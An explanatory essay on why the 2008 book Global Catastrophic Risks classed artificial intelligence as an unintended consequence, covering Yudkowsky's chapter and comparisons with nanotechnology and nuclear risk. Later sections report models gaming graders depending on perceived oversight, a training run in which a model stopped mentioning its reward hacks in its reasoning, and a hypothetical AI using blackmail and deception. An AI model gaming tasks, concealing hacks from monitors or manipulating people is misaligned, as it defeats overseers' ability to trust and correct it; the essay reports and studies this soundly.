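# Why the 2008 book Global Catastrophic Risks classed artificial intelligence as an unintended consequence

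## The 2008 book and its three kinds of risk

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is a collection of essays on dangers that could seriously harm humanity as a whole, from asteroids to nuclear war. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Milan Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, edited it for Oxford University Press. The idea for the book dates from Ćirković's stay in Oxford in 2004. About twenty-five authors wrote the twenty-two chapters, which consist of an introduction, eight chapters of background and thirteen chapters on particular risks. Those thirteen fall under three headings: risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences and risks from hostile acts.

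One of the thirteen, chapter 15, is about artificial intelligence (AI) and is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher. The editors put it under unintended consequences, with climate change and pandemics, rather than under hostile acts, with nuclear war and biological weapons. They gave no reason, so readers have to infer one from the editors' definitions, their headings and the chapter itself.

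### What counts as a global catastrophe

Bostrom and Ćirković wrote on page 1 that "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition, and they used the term loosely for a risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. On page 2 they excluded events that kill 10,000 people or do 10 billion dollars of economic damage, such as a major earthquake. They included events that kill 10 million people or do 10 trillion dollars of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region of the world escapes entirely. They left the definition vague for anything in between because they saw no need for an exact cut-off.

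By this standard, global catastrophes are not very rare. The partial list on page 3 includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, both world wars, the Nazi genocides and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Every entry is a case of war, oppression, famine or disease. AI has caused no such catastrophe, and the book presents its chapters on AI and nanotechnology as studies of hypothetical risks that would arise only if certain technologies were developed.

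To compare risks of such different sizes, they drew a grid. One axis is scope, meaning how many people a disaster affects: one person, a locality, much of the world's population, or all future generations as well. The other is intensity, meaning how badly it affects them. A harm can be imperceptible, endurable or terminal, where "terminal" covers death and also a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash personal and terminal; a recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide local and terminal. Global catastrophic risks fill the four squares where the scope is at least global and the intensity at least endurable. (Probability would be a third axis, which the editors left off the page.)

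The most severe risks in the grid are existential risks, defined on page 4 as those that threaten to extinguish Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. Bostrom and Ćirković singled these out because the first such disaster would leave no chance to learn from it and try again, so any precaution has to come beforehand.

The editors also counted risks that probably do not exist. Most physicists think that particle colliders have no potential to destroy the Earth. But the editors argued on page 5 that if we are not certain of that, there is a risk at least in a subjective sense, just as an empty cave is unsafe for a person who does not know whether a lion lives in it. They could therefore include speculative subjects alongside well-measured ones like asteroid impacts.

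The editors gave both physical and practical reasons for treating these risks as one field, though they also raised the worry that the subjects didn't belong together, comparing their project with an imaginary volume on gardening, matrix algebra and the history of Byzantium. A large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere and cool the climate. Attention and money are also scarce, and people who study one danger at a time may focus on whichever has caught the public imagination, or adopt a precaution against it that makes another danger worse.

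### The thirteen chapters and their headings

Neither axis of the grid measures cause, so a war and an asteroid that killed the same number of people would fall in the same square. Only the three headings group the risks by cause.

| Heading | Chapter | Risk | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature (Part II) | 10 | Super-volcanoes and other geophysical processes | Michael Rampino |
| Nature | 11 | Comets and asteroids | William Napier |
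| Nature | 12 | Supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, cosmic rays | Arnon Dar |
| Unintended consequences (Part III) | 13 | Climate change | David Frame, Myles Allen |
| Unintended consequences | 14 | Plagues and pandemics | Edwin Kilbourne |
| Unintended consequences | 15 | Artificial intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Unintended consequences | 16 | Particle-accelerator experiments | Frank Wilczek |
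| Unintended consequences | 17 | Social collapse | Robin Hanson |
| Hostile acts (Part IV) | 18 | Nuclear war | Joseph Cirincione |
| Hostile acts | 19 | Nuclear terrorism | William Potter, Gary Ackerman |
| Hostile acts | 20 | Biotechnology and biological weapons | Christopher Chyba, Ali Nouri |
| Hostile acts | 21 | Nanotechnology | Chris Phoenix, Mike Treder |
| Hostile acts | 22 | Totalitarian government | Bryan Caplan |

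On page 7, Bostrom and Ćirković described this arrangement as "for convenience only" and called the allocation of a risk to a heading "often fairly arbitrary". They gave three examples. The number of deaths from an earthquake, which seems a natural risk, depends on where and how people build, and a population living in tents would hardly suffer. Wind, temperature and rain affect where the fallout from a nuclear bomb goes and whether a firestorm starts, though the bomb seems a man-made risk. Starvation once came mainly from drought or a shortage of prey but now comes largely from market failures, wars and social breakdown, so it belongs at least as much under unintended consequences or hostile acts as under nature.

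The earthquake and bomb examples both blur the line between natural and human-caused risks. Nobody would call AI a natural hazard, so the distinction that matters for it is between unintended consequences and hostile acts. That distinction comes up only at the end of the famine example, where the editors left both headings open. Their caveat is a good reason not to read the placement of chapter 15 as a considered verdict on AI, but it does not show that the placement was arbitrary.

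The three headings sort risks by whether people cause the harm and, if so, whether they intend it. Risks that people do not cause go under nature, those they cause unintentionally go under unintended consequences, and those someone brings about on purpose go under hostile acts. This is a reconstruction, since Bostrom and Ćirković never set out such a procedure. But the astronomer Martin Rees came close to it in his foreword, where he wrote that humans can now cause irreversible global changes "by design or as unintended consequences" (p. x).

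Most of the chapters are easy to classify. Nobody causes a gamma-ray burst. People warm the climate, though hardly anyone wants that to happen. Terrorists who set off a nuclear bomb do so on purpose. Pandemics are harder to place, and here the editors did defend their choice, arguing that germs evolve and spread as they do because of human civilisation. Social collapse is harder still, because Hanson treats it as multiplying the damage of other disasters, which might be an earthquake, a plague or a war.

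The headings also differ in that one names consequences and the other names acts. A government that launches a nuclear attack means to destroy its enemy's cities, but not to darken the sky and ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war. The editors discussed a possible nuclear winter on page 21, as one of the delayed effects that could raise the death toll of nuclear war, but kept the whole subject under hostile acts. They classified nuclear war by the intention behind the attack, even though much of the harm might go far beyond what anyone intended.

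### Why "unintended" is wider than "accidental"

The category "unintended consequences" includes more than accidents. An accident is a single event in which a part breaks or a person makes a mistake, and harm follows. Chapter 16 deals with accidents of this kind, in which an experiment could go wrong on a particular day. Wilczek considers whether a collider might create a tiny black hole that swallows the planet, a particle of "strange" matter that converts all ordinary matter it touches, or a change in the vacuum of space that spreads outward at nearly the speed of light. He finds all three exceedingly unlikely, partly because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at far higher energies for billions of years without any such effect.

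A coal-fired power station, by contrast, contributes to climate change while working as its engineers designed it to. Rees explained on page viii why the harm builds up. Carbon dioxide from Britain has no more effect in Britain than in Australia, and the worst of the damage lies a century or more ahead, so polluters feel little of the harm they cause. On the next page he called climate change and similar dangers "threats without enemies".

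People can foresee an unintended consequence decades ahead, and even estimate its size, yet go on causing it. For example, the introduction reports on page 15 the United Nations climate panel's central estimates of warming by the end of the century if governments made no effort to cut emissions. They range from 1.8°C to 4.0°C, depending on the scenario.

Hanson's account of social collapse is similar. In a passage the editors quote on page 20, a judge who would normally refuse bribes takes one because his life is at stake. Other people then expect to get away with theft, and still others stop making investments that thieves might take. Each person has an understandable reason for what he does, and none is trying to bring down the economy.

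The heading that covers AI therefore includes both single failures and slow harms that add up from many people's ordinary conduct. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI could destroy humanity even if nobody intended harm, which is closer to a single failure. A gradual harm from AI, with no malfunction and no malicious actor, would also fit easily under this heading.

### How earlier authors divided the field

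Bostrom, one of the 2008 book's editors, had used a different scheme in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by outcome. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. "Crunches" leave humanity alive but permanently unable to develop further. In a "shriek", an advanced, "posthuman" civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation arises but slowly loses everything we value. Intention plays no part in this scheme, and the definition of a bang covers both accidents and deliberate acts of destruction.

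AI therefore appears in several places. The bangs include a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, whose makers give it the wrong goals by mistake. In Bostrom's example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The shrieks include a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. They also include a repressive world government, which a small group might found if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. In that case, the AI could work as its owners intended and still impose their wishes on everyone else.

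Bostrom's 2002 list of bangs, which runs roughly from most to least probable, includes nanotechnology twice, with deliberate misuse first and accidental misuse sixth. Superintelligence appears once, in fourth place, as a programming mistake. The 2008 book put nanotechnology under hostile acts and AI under unintended consequences. The match is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of what the two editors had in mind six years later, and the case of the small group with its obedient superintelligence does not fit it. Bostrom also warned in the 2002 paper that the line between accident and design can blur. States build nuclear arsenals on purpose, but keeping the missiles on hair-trigger alert risks a war that nobody chose.

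Rees had written about similar risks in *Our Final Century* (2003). The bookseller eCampus's contents list for that book shows one chapter on natural hazards, another on human threats to the Earth, and a third called "Post-2000 Threats: Terror and Error", which combines malice and mistake. No chapter title mentions AI, but reviews place it among the new technologies. *End of the world?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists superintelligent computers with engineered pathogens and runaway nanomachines, and The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, lists super-intelligent robots with similar dangers. Going by these reviews, Rees grouped AI with other dangers because they were new, regardless of who might misuse or mishandle them. His foreword to the 2008 book distinguishes harm from humanity's collective impact from harm caused by newly powerful individuals or small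 groups. It mentions AI in a few sentences about a post-human era that may be centuries away, and doesn't place it in either category.

The 2008 scheme most closely resembles the one that Richard Posner, an American federal appeals judge, used in *Catastrophe* (2004). Posner's opening chapter, *What are the catastrophic risks, and how catastrophic are they?*, starts with natural catastrophes and divides the man-made ones into scientific accidents, "other unintended man-made catastrophes" and intentional catastrophes. As Edward Parson observed in *The Big One* (2007), a review, Posner ended up with one main risk in each class: asteroid impacts, a collider disaster, global warming and bioterrorism.

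The word "other" in Posner's third class implies that scientific accidents are one kind of unintended catastrophe and global warming is another. Merging these two classes gives the threefold division of the 2008 book. Bostrom and Ćirković did not say in their introduction whether they took this division from Posner, who wrote chapter 9 of their book. The shorter scheme lost a useful distinction, because it put colliders and climate change under one heading. Like the editors, Posner did not think the classes were strictly separate. Michael Stone, in *Anti-Prognostication* (2005), noted Posner's concession that catastrophes of different classes can act together, as when an asteroid strikes a planet that people have already warmed.

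It is less clear where Posner put AI. Joseph St. Cyr, reviewing *Catastrophe* in 2006, mentioned failures of robots and computers right after particle accelerators and before the unintended catastrophes. This suggests that Posner classed AI with scientific accidents, but only weakly, because St. Cyr mentioned biological weapons in the same passage and Posner counted those as intentional. Reviewers also disagreed about how seriously Posner took the danger. According to Parson, Posner quickly dismissed superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advance. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile review in Mises Daily, describes him as disturbed by robots that might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". AI was not among the four risks to which he gave most of his attention.

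The headings in *Global Catastrophic Risks* caused little controversy when the book came out in 2008. Seth Baum, reviewing it for the journal Risk Analysis in 2009, called the categories fuzzy, as the editors had, but helpful for organising the material. Like the editors, he noted the overlap between nature and human action, but he added that risks can often emerge from a mixture of intended and unintended acts, which the editors had hardly discussed. Baum did not apply this point to AI, and he did not object to the placement of any chapter. He welcomed the chapters on AI and nanotechnology because neither subject had strong institutional support for research, and he found biodiversity the most striking omission.

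## The artificial intelligence chapter: catastrophe without bad intentions

Yudkowsky opens chapter 15, *Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it (p. 308). Statistics give a small annual probability for an asteroid strike, and physicists can use a well-tested theory to rule out most collider disasters. Nobody has such statistics or such a theory for AI, and he thinks this makes an AI catastrophe more worrying.

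Most of the disasters in the chapter begin with a false belief, and two of the examples don't require anyone to want a disaster. In the first, on page 312, researchers assemble an AI from working pieces of code without understanding the combined system, and assume the result will be friendly. In the second, on page 314, someone builds a powerful AI and doesn't much care what it does, because he thinks it is too weak to hurt anybody. Yudkowsky compares the first to pressing a button with a mistaken idea of what it does, and the second to building a button without asking what it does.

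### Why human motives are a poor guide to machines

People usually predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place. This works well among humans, and Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain why. Suppose a complex trait needs ten genes, and each gene occurs independently in half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) will have all ten, so natural selection can hardly favour the trait. A complex trait can evolve only if nearly every member of the species already has the parts it needs. This is why people in every known culture feel joy, anger and fear, and show them with the same facial expressions.

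An AI would have no such ancestry. He suggests that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. But people find it hard to stop treating every mind as human, even when they know better. He cites a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects believed that God could be in many places at once. When they retold stories about God, however, they described someone who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, an imaginary computer with sensors covering the whole Earth, and humanised it too, though less strongly.

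This matters to the chapter's placement because hatred, envy and the wish to rule are human motives. If an AI need not have them, a machine that turns on its makers out of resentment belongs to fiction. The same reasoning weakens the hope that a clever machine will be kind. Yudkowsky calls any jump from what an AI could do to what it will do the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that does not mean the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. People make the same mistake when they argue that an AI would wipe out humanity, or cure diseases, because it could.

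Yudkowsky replaces the idea of a humanlike mind with that of an "optimization process", a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. His example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport. A car factory also hits a small target, because almost every way of arranging the atoms of a Toyota Corolla would give a heap of scrap. A working car is therefore evidence of a powerful process aimed at producing one. Natural selection hits small targets too, such as a working eye, without having a mind.

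A powerful AI would push the world towards whatever target its design contained. If that target made no allowance for people, they would die because they were in the way. Yudkowsky writes on page 333, "You are made out of atoms that it can use for something else." The harm would be a by-product that neither the builders nor the AI intended.

### Building the wrong thing

Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" to mean both an AI whose makers have succeeded in giving it good motives and the study of how to build one. On page 318 he divides failed attempts into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the AI does not work as its makers think it does. In a philosophical failure, they try to build the wrong thing, which would benefit nobody even if they succeeded.

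His example of a philosophical failure is the support that many honest and intelligent people gave communism in the late nineteenth century. They expected it to bring workers shorter hours and better lives, and they could not yet learn from the Soviet Union's example. He concludes on page 319 that people who cause huge catastrophes "need not be evil, or even unusually stupid." If we blame every tragedy on wickedness or stupidity, he argues, we will see neither in ourselves and decide that we could not cause one.

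Suppose a programmer builds an AI to install communism, libertarianism or some other favourite system. The programmer predicts that the system will make people happier and richer, and judges that this would be good. An AI could correct the prediction if its makers allowed it to. Programmers living before Copernicus would have believed that the Sun went round the Earth, but an AI they built with sound rules of inference could still have found out otherwise. A programmer who makes communism itself the goal prevents this kind of correction. The AI will carry on installing communism however badly it turns out, because the programmer never gave it the goal of making people happier and richer.

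The AI built to impose a political system is the chapter's clearest case of well-meaning builders, but it fits awkwardly under the heading "unintended consequences". The AI does exactly what its maker asked, which is to impose the system on everyone else, many of whom would presumably refuse it. Only the maker's good intentions separate this from a seizure of power. The book places Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarian government, which deals with the regime the communists went on to create, under hostile acts. Yudkowsky mentions that "other motives came into play" once the communists held power, and the same could happen to a programmer.

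### Learning the wrong lesson

The example of a technical failure is a story about the US Army, in which researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 200 photographs, half showing tanks among trees and half showing only trees. They trained the network on fifty of each, and it classified the other hundred correctly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

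Yudkowsky says in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, since he could find no first-hand report of it. It is poor evidence that such failures happen, but it illustrates how one could. The researchers had tested their network honestly, on photographs it had never seen, but the test missed the problem because those photographs had the same hidden pattern as the training photographs.

Yudkowsky then applies the lesson to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In 2001 Hibbard suggested that simple machines could first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently build what the machines had learned into more powerful ones as basic values, so that these were rewarded when people were happy and penalised when people were unhappy. Yudkowsky asks whether such an AI, once superintelligent,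 would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

The danger arises when the AI becomes more capable. A weak AI can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves as its makers hope. A far more capable AI could manufacture unlimited numbers of objects that its learned test also counts as smiles, and by then its makers might not be able to correct it. Many people reply that such an intelligent machine would surely know what its makers had meant. Yudkowsky answers on page 322 that nobody gives the code to the AI to review, because the code is the AI. He thinks an AI that acts on what people mean is possible, but somebody would have to work out how to build it.

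### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard saw a draft of the chapter in 2006 and objected on a public mailing list. He said he had never proposed using networks like the Army's, and he argued that tiny smiley faces would not fool a superintelligence, because it would recognise human expressions better than any human does. He had also changed his plan in a 2004 paper, which proposed that the machine keep learning what human happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the reward.

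Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, explained that he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and Hibbard had put the idea in a peer-reviewed journal. He maintained his criticism, arguing that a galaxy-sized network trained on the same photographs would have made the same mistake about the tanks. He also argued that an AI's makers would not correct it for making molecular smiley faces early on, because it could not yet make any. Once it could, their frowns would count for little against a vast number of artificial smiles.

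Nine days later, Hibbard's own *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) called the scenario inconsistent because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being. The message also quotes the most precise version of Yudkowsky's argument, which distinguishes telling things apart from sorting them as people would wish. Suppose the training examples are three smiles marked as good and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as bad. The rule "human smiles are good" fits all fifteen examples, and so does the rule "anything shaped like a smile is good". The two rules give different answers only for smiley faces, which the training examples do not include. More intelligence will help the machine tell a face from a drawing, but it will not determine which rule the machine learned in training.

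Hibbard answered that humans face the same problem and solve it by constantly checking their classifications against other people's. A machine rewarded for agreeing with the human consensus would learn that consensus, and people agree on few things more firmly than on what counts as a human. He withdrew the idea of permanently fixing how a machine recognizes happiness. He claimed only that his newer design was "more likely" to be friendly, which he considered about the best anyone could offer because he thought proof impossible.

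Hibbard was right about recognition, since today's AI models easily tell a smiling person from a drawing of one. But Yudkowsky had already granted this in 2006, and his doubt was about what a trained system would go on to do. *Why do models task game*, a recent investigation on the Alignment Forum, supports that doubt. It examines why current models look for ways to get credit for a task without doing what the user wanted. In one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, this behaviour depended partly on whether the model believed someone was overseeing it and on how capable it thought the grader was. Lack of intelligence does not explain behaviour that varies with the model's view of its supervision. Still, this behaviour is far less severe than filling a galaxy with smiley faces, and the models in the study remained under their makers' control.

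### Fermi's reactor and the sudden leap

A misdirected AI is a catastrophe only if people cannot stop it, and Yudkowsky thinks they might not be able to mainly because it could improve so quickly. An AI that became good at programming could improve its own code, which would make it better at programming, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky uses the story of the first nuclear reactor to show that slow, steady work can produce a sudden result, in reply to the common objection that AI research moves slowly.

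Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942, out of layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another is called k. The reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. The crew finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December, and the next afternoon Fermi had them pull out the last control rod, a little at a time, until the reaction kept itself going.

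The value of k that day was 1.0006, so each generation of neutrons was only 0.06% larger than the one before. But a generation lasted about a tenth of a second, which allows 1,200 generations in two minutes, and

1.0006^1200 ≈ 2.

The intensity therefore doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for twenty-eight minutes, or fourteen doublings, which multiplied the intensity by about 16,000.

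Even this pace was manageable only because uranium fission releases some of its neutrons late. Every hundred fissions release 242 neutrons almost at once and another 1.58, on average, about ten seconds later. Those few late neutrons raise the average time per generation to roughly a tenth of a second. Without them, a generation would have lasted about a ten-thousandth of a second. At the same growth per generation, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to push a rod back in.

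Yudkowsky contrasts a nuclear chain reaction in which each fission causes an average of 0.9994 further fissions with one in which it causes 1.0006. At 0.9994, one fission leads on average to about 1,700 in all before the chain ends, while at 1.0006 the chain has no such limit. The physicists crossed from one to the other by adding material at the same steady rate as before. Yudkowsky argues that programmers might likewise improve an AI gradually until one self-improvement leads on average to slightly more than one other, after which progress would run at the machine's speed instead of theirs.

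He calls the analogy loose. Fermi had a theory that predicted when the pile would go critical, but nobody has one for AI. The reactor also gives no reason to think that an AI would ever pass the threshold. If the easy improvements come first and each later one takes more work, the AI's equivalent of k could fall as fast as the AI improves.

Yudkowsky also gives arguments for a leap in intelligence that do not involve an AI rewriting itself. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with six times the prefrontal cortex, and that was enough to take humans from caves to skyscrapers. A promising prototype might also attract $100 million of investment and suddenly run on a thousand times as much computing power, though he doubts that it would become a thousand times as intelligent. These arguments show that a leap is possible. On page 336 he says that he cannot calculate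 the probability of a sharp jump, but that in his opinion one is likely.

If there is a leap, the first AI to make it may determine humanity's future. Yudkowsky calls this a first-mover effect, which he says requires that the first AI past the threshold could destroy humanity if it were unfriendly and could protect humanity from all later AIs if it were Friendly. Even a short lead could be enough. In one of his examples, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival and achieves molecular manufacturing six hours before it, which gives it time to disable the rival. People would then have to get Friendly AI right only once and in only one place, but on the first attempt and before anybody built an AI to a lower standard.

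### Why the chapter fits under unintended consequences

Bostrom and Ćirković defended their placement of pandemics but not their placement of AI, so any account of their reasons for the latter is a reconstruction. The AI chapter suggests several possible reasons.

The simplest reason is that the people in the chapter's stories mean well. The communists were idealists, Hibbard wanted machines to love us, and the tank researchers were trying to do their job. Yudkowsky also assumes in passing, on page 334, that most AI researchers will not want to make an unfriendly AI. He does not argue for this, but it fits his picture of the field in 2007, in which researchers were less reckless about safety than unaware that it was part of the problem. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, listed self-improvement among its topics but did not mention safety.

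These points show that AI could cause a catastrophe by mistake, but they don't rule out a deliberate one, and most technologies raise both worries. A stronger reason to class AI as an unintended consequence is that a superintelligence would be difficult to control. Imagine that one group builds a superintelligence to cure cancer and another builds one to destroy an enemy country. Both have to give the machine a goal and make sure that it pursues only that goal. If neither knows how, both may end up with an AI that dismantles the planet for some purpose of its own, destroying the attacking country along with its enemy. The outcome depends on whether the builders know how to direct the system, not on what they want it to do. By contrast, people who launch a nuclear missile can choose which city it hits.

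Yudkowsky never states the argument in quite this form, but his chapter contains all its parts. On page 328 he says that it is acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, or to succeed at both, but not to succeed at AI alone. This applies to any builder, whatever their motive. He adds that faster computers make it easier to succeed at AI alone, because they let people build an AI with less understanding of how it works.

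The editors add in their introduction that this risk leaves people either wholly safe or doomed. If so, AI would be useless as a weapon, because an attacker could not hope to survive it. A government that starts a nuclear war can hope that some of its people will survive in shelters, and one that releases a germ can vaccinate its soldiers beforehand. Someone who wanted humanity to end might still build such an AI deliberately, but such people are a much smaller group than the potential attackers discussed in the chapters on nuclear and biological weapons.

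Some of the chapter's language does suggest bad intentions. Yudkowsky writes several times of "hostile AI", and on page 341 he lists "rogue AI" beside nuclear war. In one of his scenarios, a fast-thinking AI orders custom DNA by email, then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to mix the proteins that will become its first tiny machines. We would call this a hostile act if a person did it. The chapter belongs under unintended consequences only if human intentions are the only ones that count and the AI is treated as something humans made.

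The argument from control also doesn't apply to builders who succeed in giving their system the motivations they intend. Yudkowsky hopes that they will succeed, and he describes Friendly AI as an AI "created with specified motivations". But a method that let good people specify an AI's motivations might let bad people do so too, a possibility the chapter hardly discusses. The more its programme succeeded, the more the builders' intentions would matter, and the weaker this reason for classing AI as an unintended consequence would become.

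### What remains if progress is gradual

Yudkowsky's case did not depend entirely on a sudden leap. On page 337 he wrote that if none came, people could switch to making sure that most AIs were Friendly, and the work done to prepare for a leap would still be useful. His argument about human motives does not depend on speed, because a slowly developed AI would be no more likely to share our emotions than a quickly developed one. A philosophical failure does not require a leap either, since people have adopted bad political systems without AI.

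Technical failures also happen without bad intentions, and there are now better examples than the tank story, including one in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for misconduct such as "reward hacking", in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning, Google analysed one of its existing training runs.

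Cheng (2026) reproduced the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, the model wrote less about its hacks, but there was no sign that it hacked less. Words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually go with hacking became 26% more frequent. The model did not mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and about 36.4% by the end.

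This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. Unlike the tank story, however, it had a comparison. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure probably made the model stop mentioning it. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the pressure also caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned high scores.

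Developers can also put this kind of pressure on a model without meaning to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic, another leading developer, did so more than once by training against the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. Redwood's researchers worry that such training could make this reasoning misleading, so that bad behaviour it would have exposed looks innocent.

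This closely resembles the tank story. In both cases the model learned something that normally goes with what its makers wanted, and the usual check was reassuring. Anyone at Google who looked only at how often the model mentioned shortcuts would have thought it was taking fewer of them. Neither case involved bad intentions or a leap in intelligence.

But the mistake was also correctable, and gradual progress makes correction easier. The smiley-face scenario requires an AI to go from harmless to uncontrollable before anyone has seen it do something strange. If capability grows in small steps, each new situation differs only a little from the last, and developers have many chances to notice a fault and retrain the system. These chances help less if the fault is hidden, as it partly was at Google. But developers still have more chances than Yudkowsky's builders, who cannot recover from the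 first failure after a leap in capability.

The first-mover effect depends much more heavily on the leap. With steady progress, many developers would have systems of similar strength, and no single AI could easily disable the rest. People would then face a range of smaller disasters, some of which they would survive and learn from, rather than the editors' choice between complete safety and complete doom. Yudkowsky accepts on page 334 that laws could help in such a world, for example by making researchers publish their safety plans or by penalising those whose AIs caused damage.

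Gradual progress can still be very fast, however, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Google's Safety Plan*, a commentary on the safety plan of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. He adds that sudden jumps remain possible too. A new model may look like a big jump to its users although its developers saw it improve day by day. Yudkowsky's argument depends on whether people have time to respond, and they could run out of time whether progress is smooth or sudden.

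Gradual progress weakens the argument from control more than the others. That argument compares builders who cannot aim a superintelligence at all, but under gradual progress there is a long period when people can aim their systems fairly well, and those systems are powerful but not unstoppable. An AI that usually does what its user asks will usually do so for a criminal too, as recent attacks by people using AI have shown. During that period the user's intentions affect who gets hurt, and a catastrophe could fit either of the book's two headings.

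## Nanotechnology, disease and nuclear war: how the book sorted risks that fit two headings

Like AI, nanotechnology, disease and nuclear war could have gone under either heading in the book, because they all involve deliberate attacks as well as harm that nobody wants. Where Bostrom and Ćirković put them is some of the best evidence of what rule, if any, they applied to AI.

### Molecular manufacturing

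Nanotechnology is the closest case, because chapter 21 also deals mainly with a technology that did not yet exist. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who wrote the chapter, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research and advocacy group. They begin by setting aside most of the field. They see no new global catastrophic risk in the very small particles that ordinary factories already make, such as those that block ultraviolet light in sunscreen. They worry about molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects by joining molecules in exact positions.

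These machines would work inside a "nanofactory", which might weigh about a kilogram and fit on a desk. It would take in a simple chemical, follow a computer file and produce its own weight in goods within hours. It could also make another nanofactory. If nanofactories made their own solar collectors and chemical plants too, the book's nanotechnology chapter speculates, total capacity could double every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single factory would become about a thousand in a month, after ten doublings.

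Most of the dangers in the chapter come from what people might choose to build. On page 488 Phoenix and Treder imagine a pilotless aircraft that releases thousands of smaller ones, some weighing less than a gram, which spread out and find targets by sight. They think a briefcase full of such weapons could kill a large share of the people in a stadium. They also expect an arms race in these weapons to be less stable than the Cold War. Many countries could join it, because a starter nanofactory would be cheap and easy to smuggle. Governments could hide their factories and multiply them quickly, so a country unsure of its rival's strength might strike first. Countries that made everything at home would also trade less, so they would lose less by fighting.

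But the chapter also describes plenty of unintended harm. Automated factories and robots could put people out of work faster than they could find other jobs. Well-meant engineering projects could upset the climate, for example if solar collectors covered enough land or sea to change how much sunlight the Earth reflects. The chapter calls the chance that someone builds and releases devastating weapons by accident "considerable", and suggests an over-sensitive automated system as a possible cause (p. 499).

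The best-known nanotechnology disaster is also an accident. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, who first described molecular manufacturing in detail, warned that tiny self-copying machines might escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves. Phoenix and Treder call this "ecophagy", and on page 495 they rule out the accidental version. A nanofactory would not need the self-contained, self-copying machines Drexler had imagined. To survive in the wild, a robot would have to move around, find raw materials, turn them into power and parts, and carry a complete blueprint of itself. Nobody would give a factory component all these abilities by mistake. An irresponsible hobbyist, a doomsday sect or a blackmailer might still build such a robot on purpose, and Phoenix and Treder could not rule out a global catastrophe if one did.

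This change in the expected design affects how one would classify the technology. If a factory accident could have destroyed all life, nanotechnology would have fitted under unintended consequences, beside the particle colliders. The chapter dismisses that accident and ranks two other dangers, global war and domination by governments with nanofactories, "well above the others" (p. 498). The heading "hostile acts" matches that ranking, although it does not cover everything in the chapter.

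### How nanotechnology differs from AI

Most of Yudkowsky's examples involve well-meaning builders who get something they did not want, while most of Phoenix and Treder's involve governments, criminals or fanatics who get what they wanted and harm other people in the process.

This difference depends on control. A nanofactory makes what its file specifies, and on page 493 Phoenix and Treder point out that its owner could produce any weapon in its repertoire without skill. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to write the equivalent file for an AI's goals. This supports the suggestion that the editors put AI under unintended consequences because its builders could not direct it.

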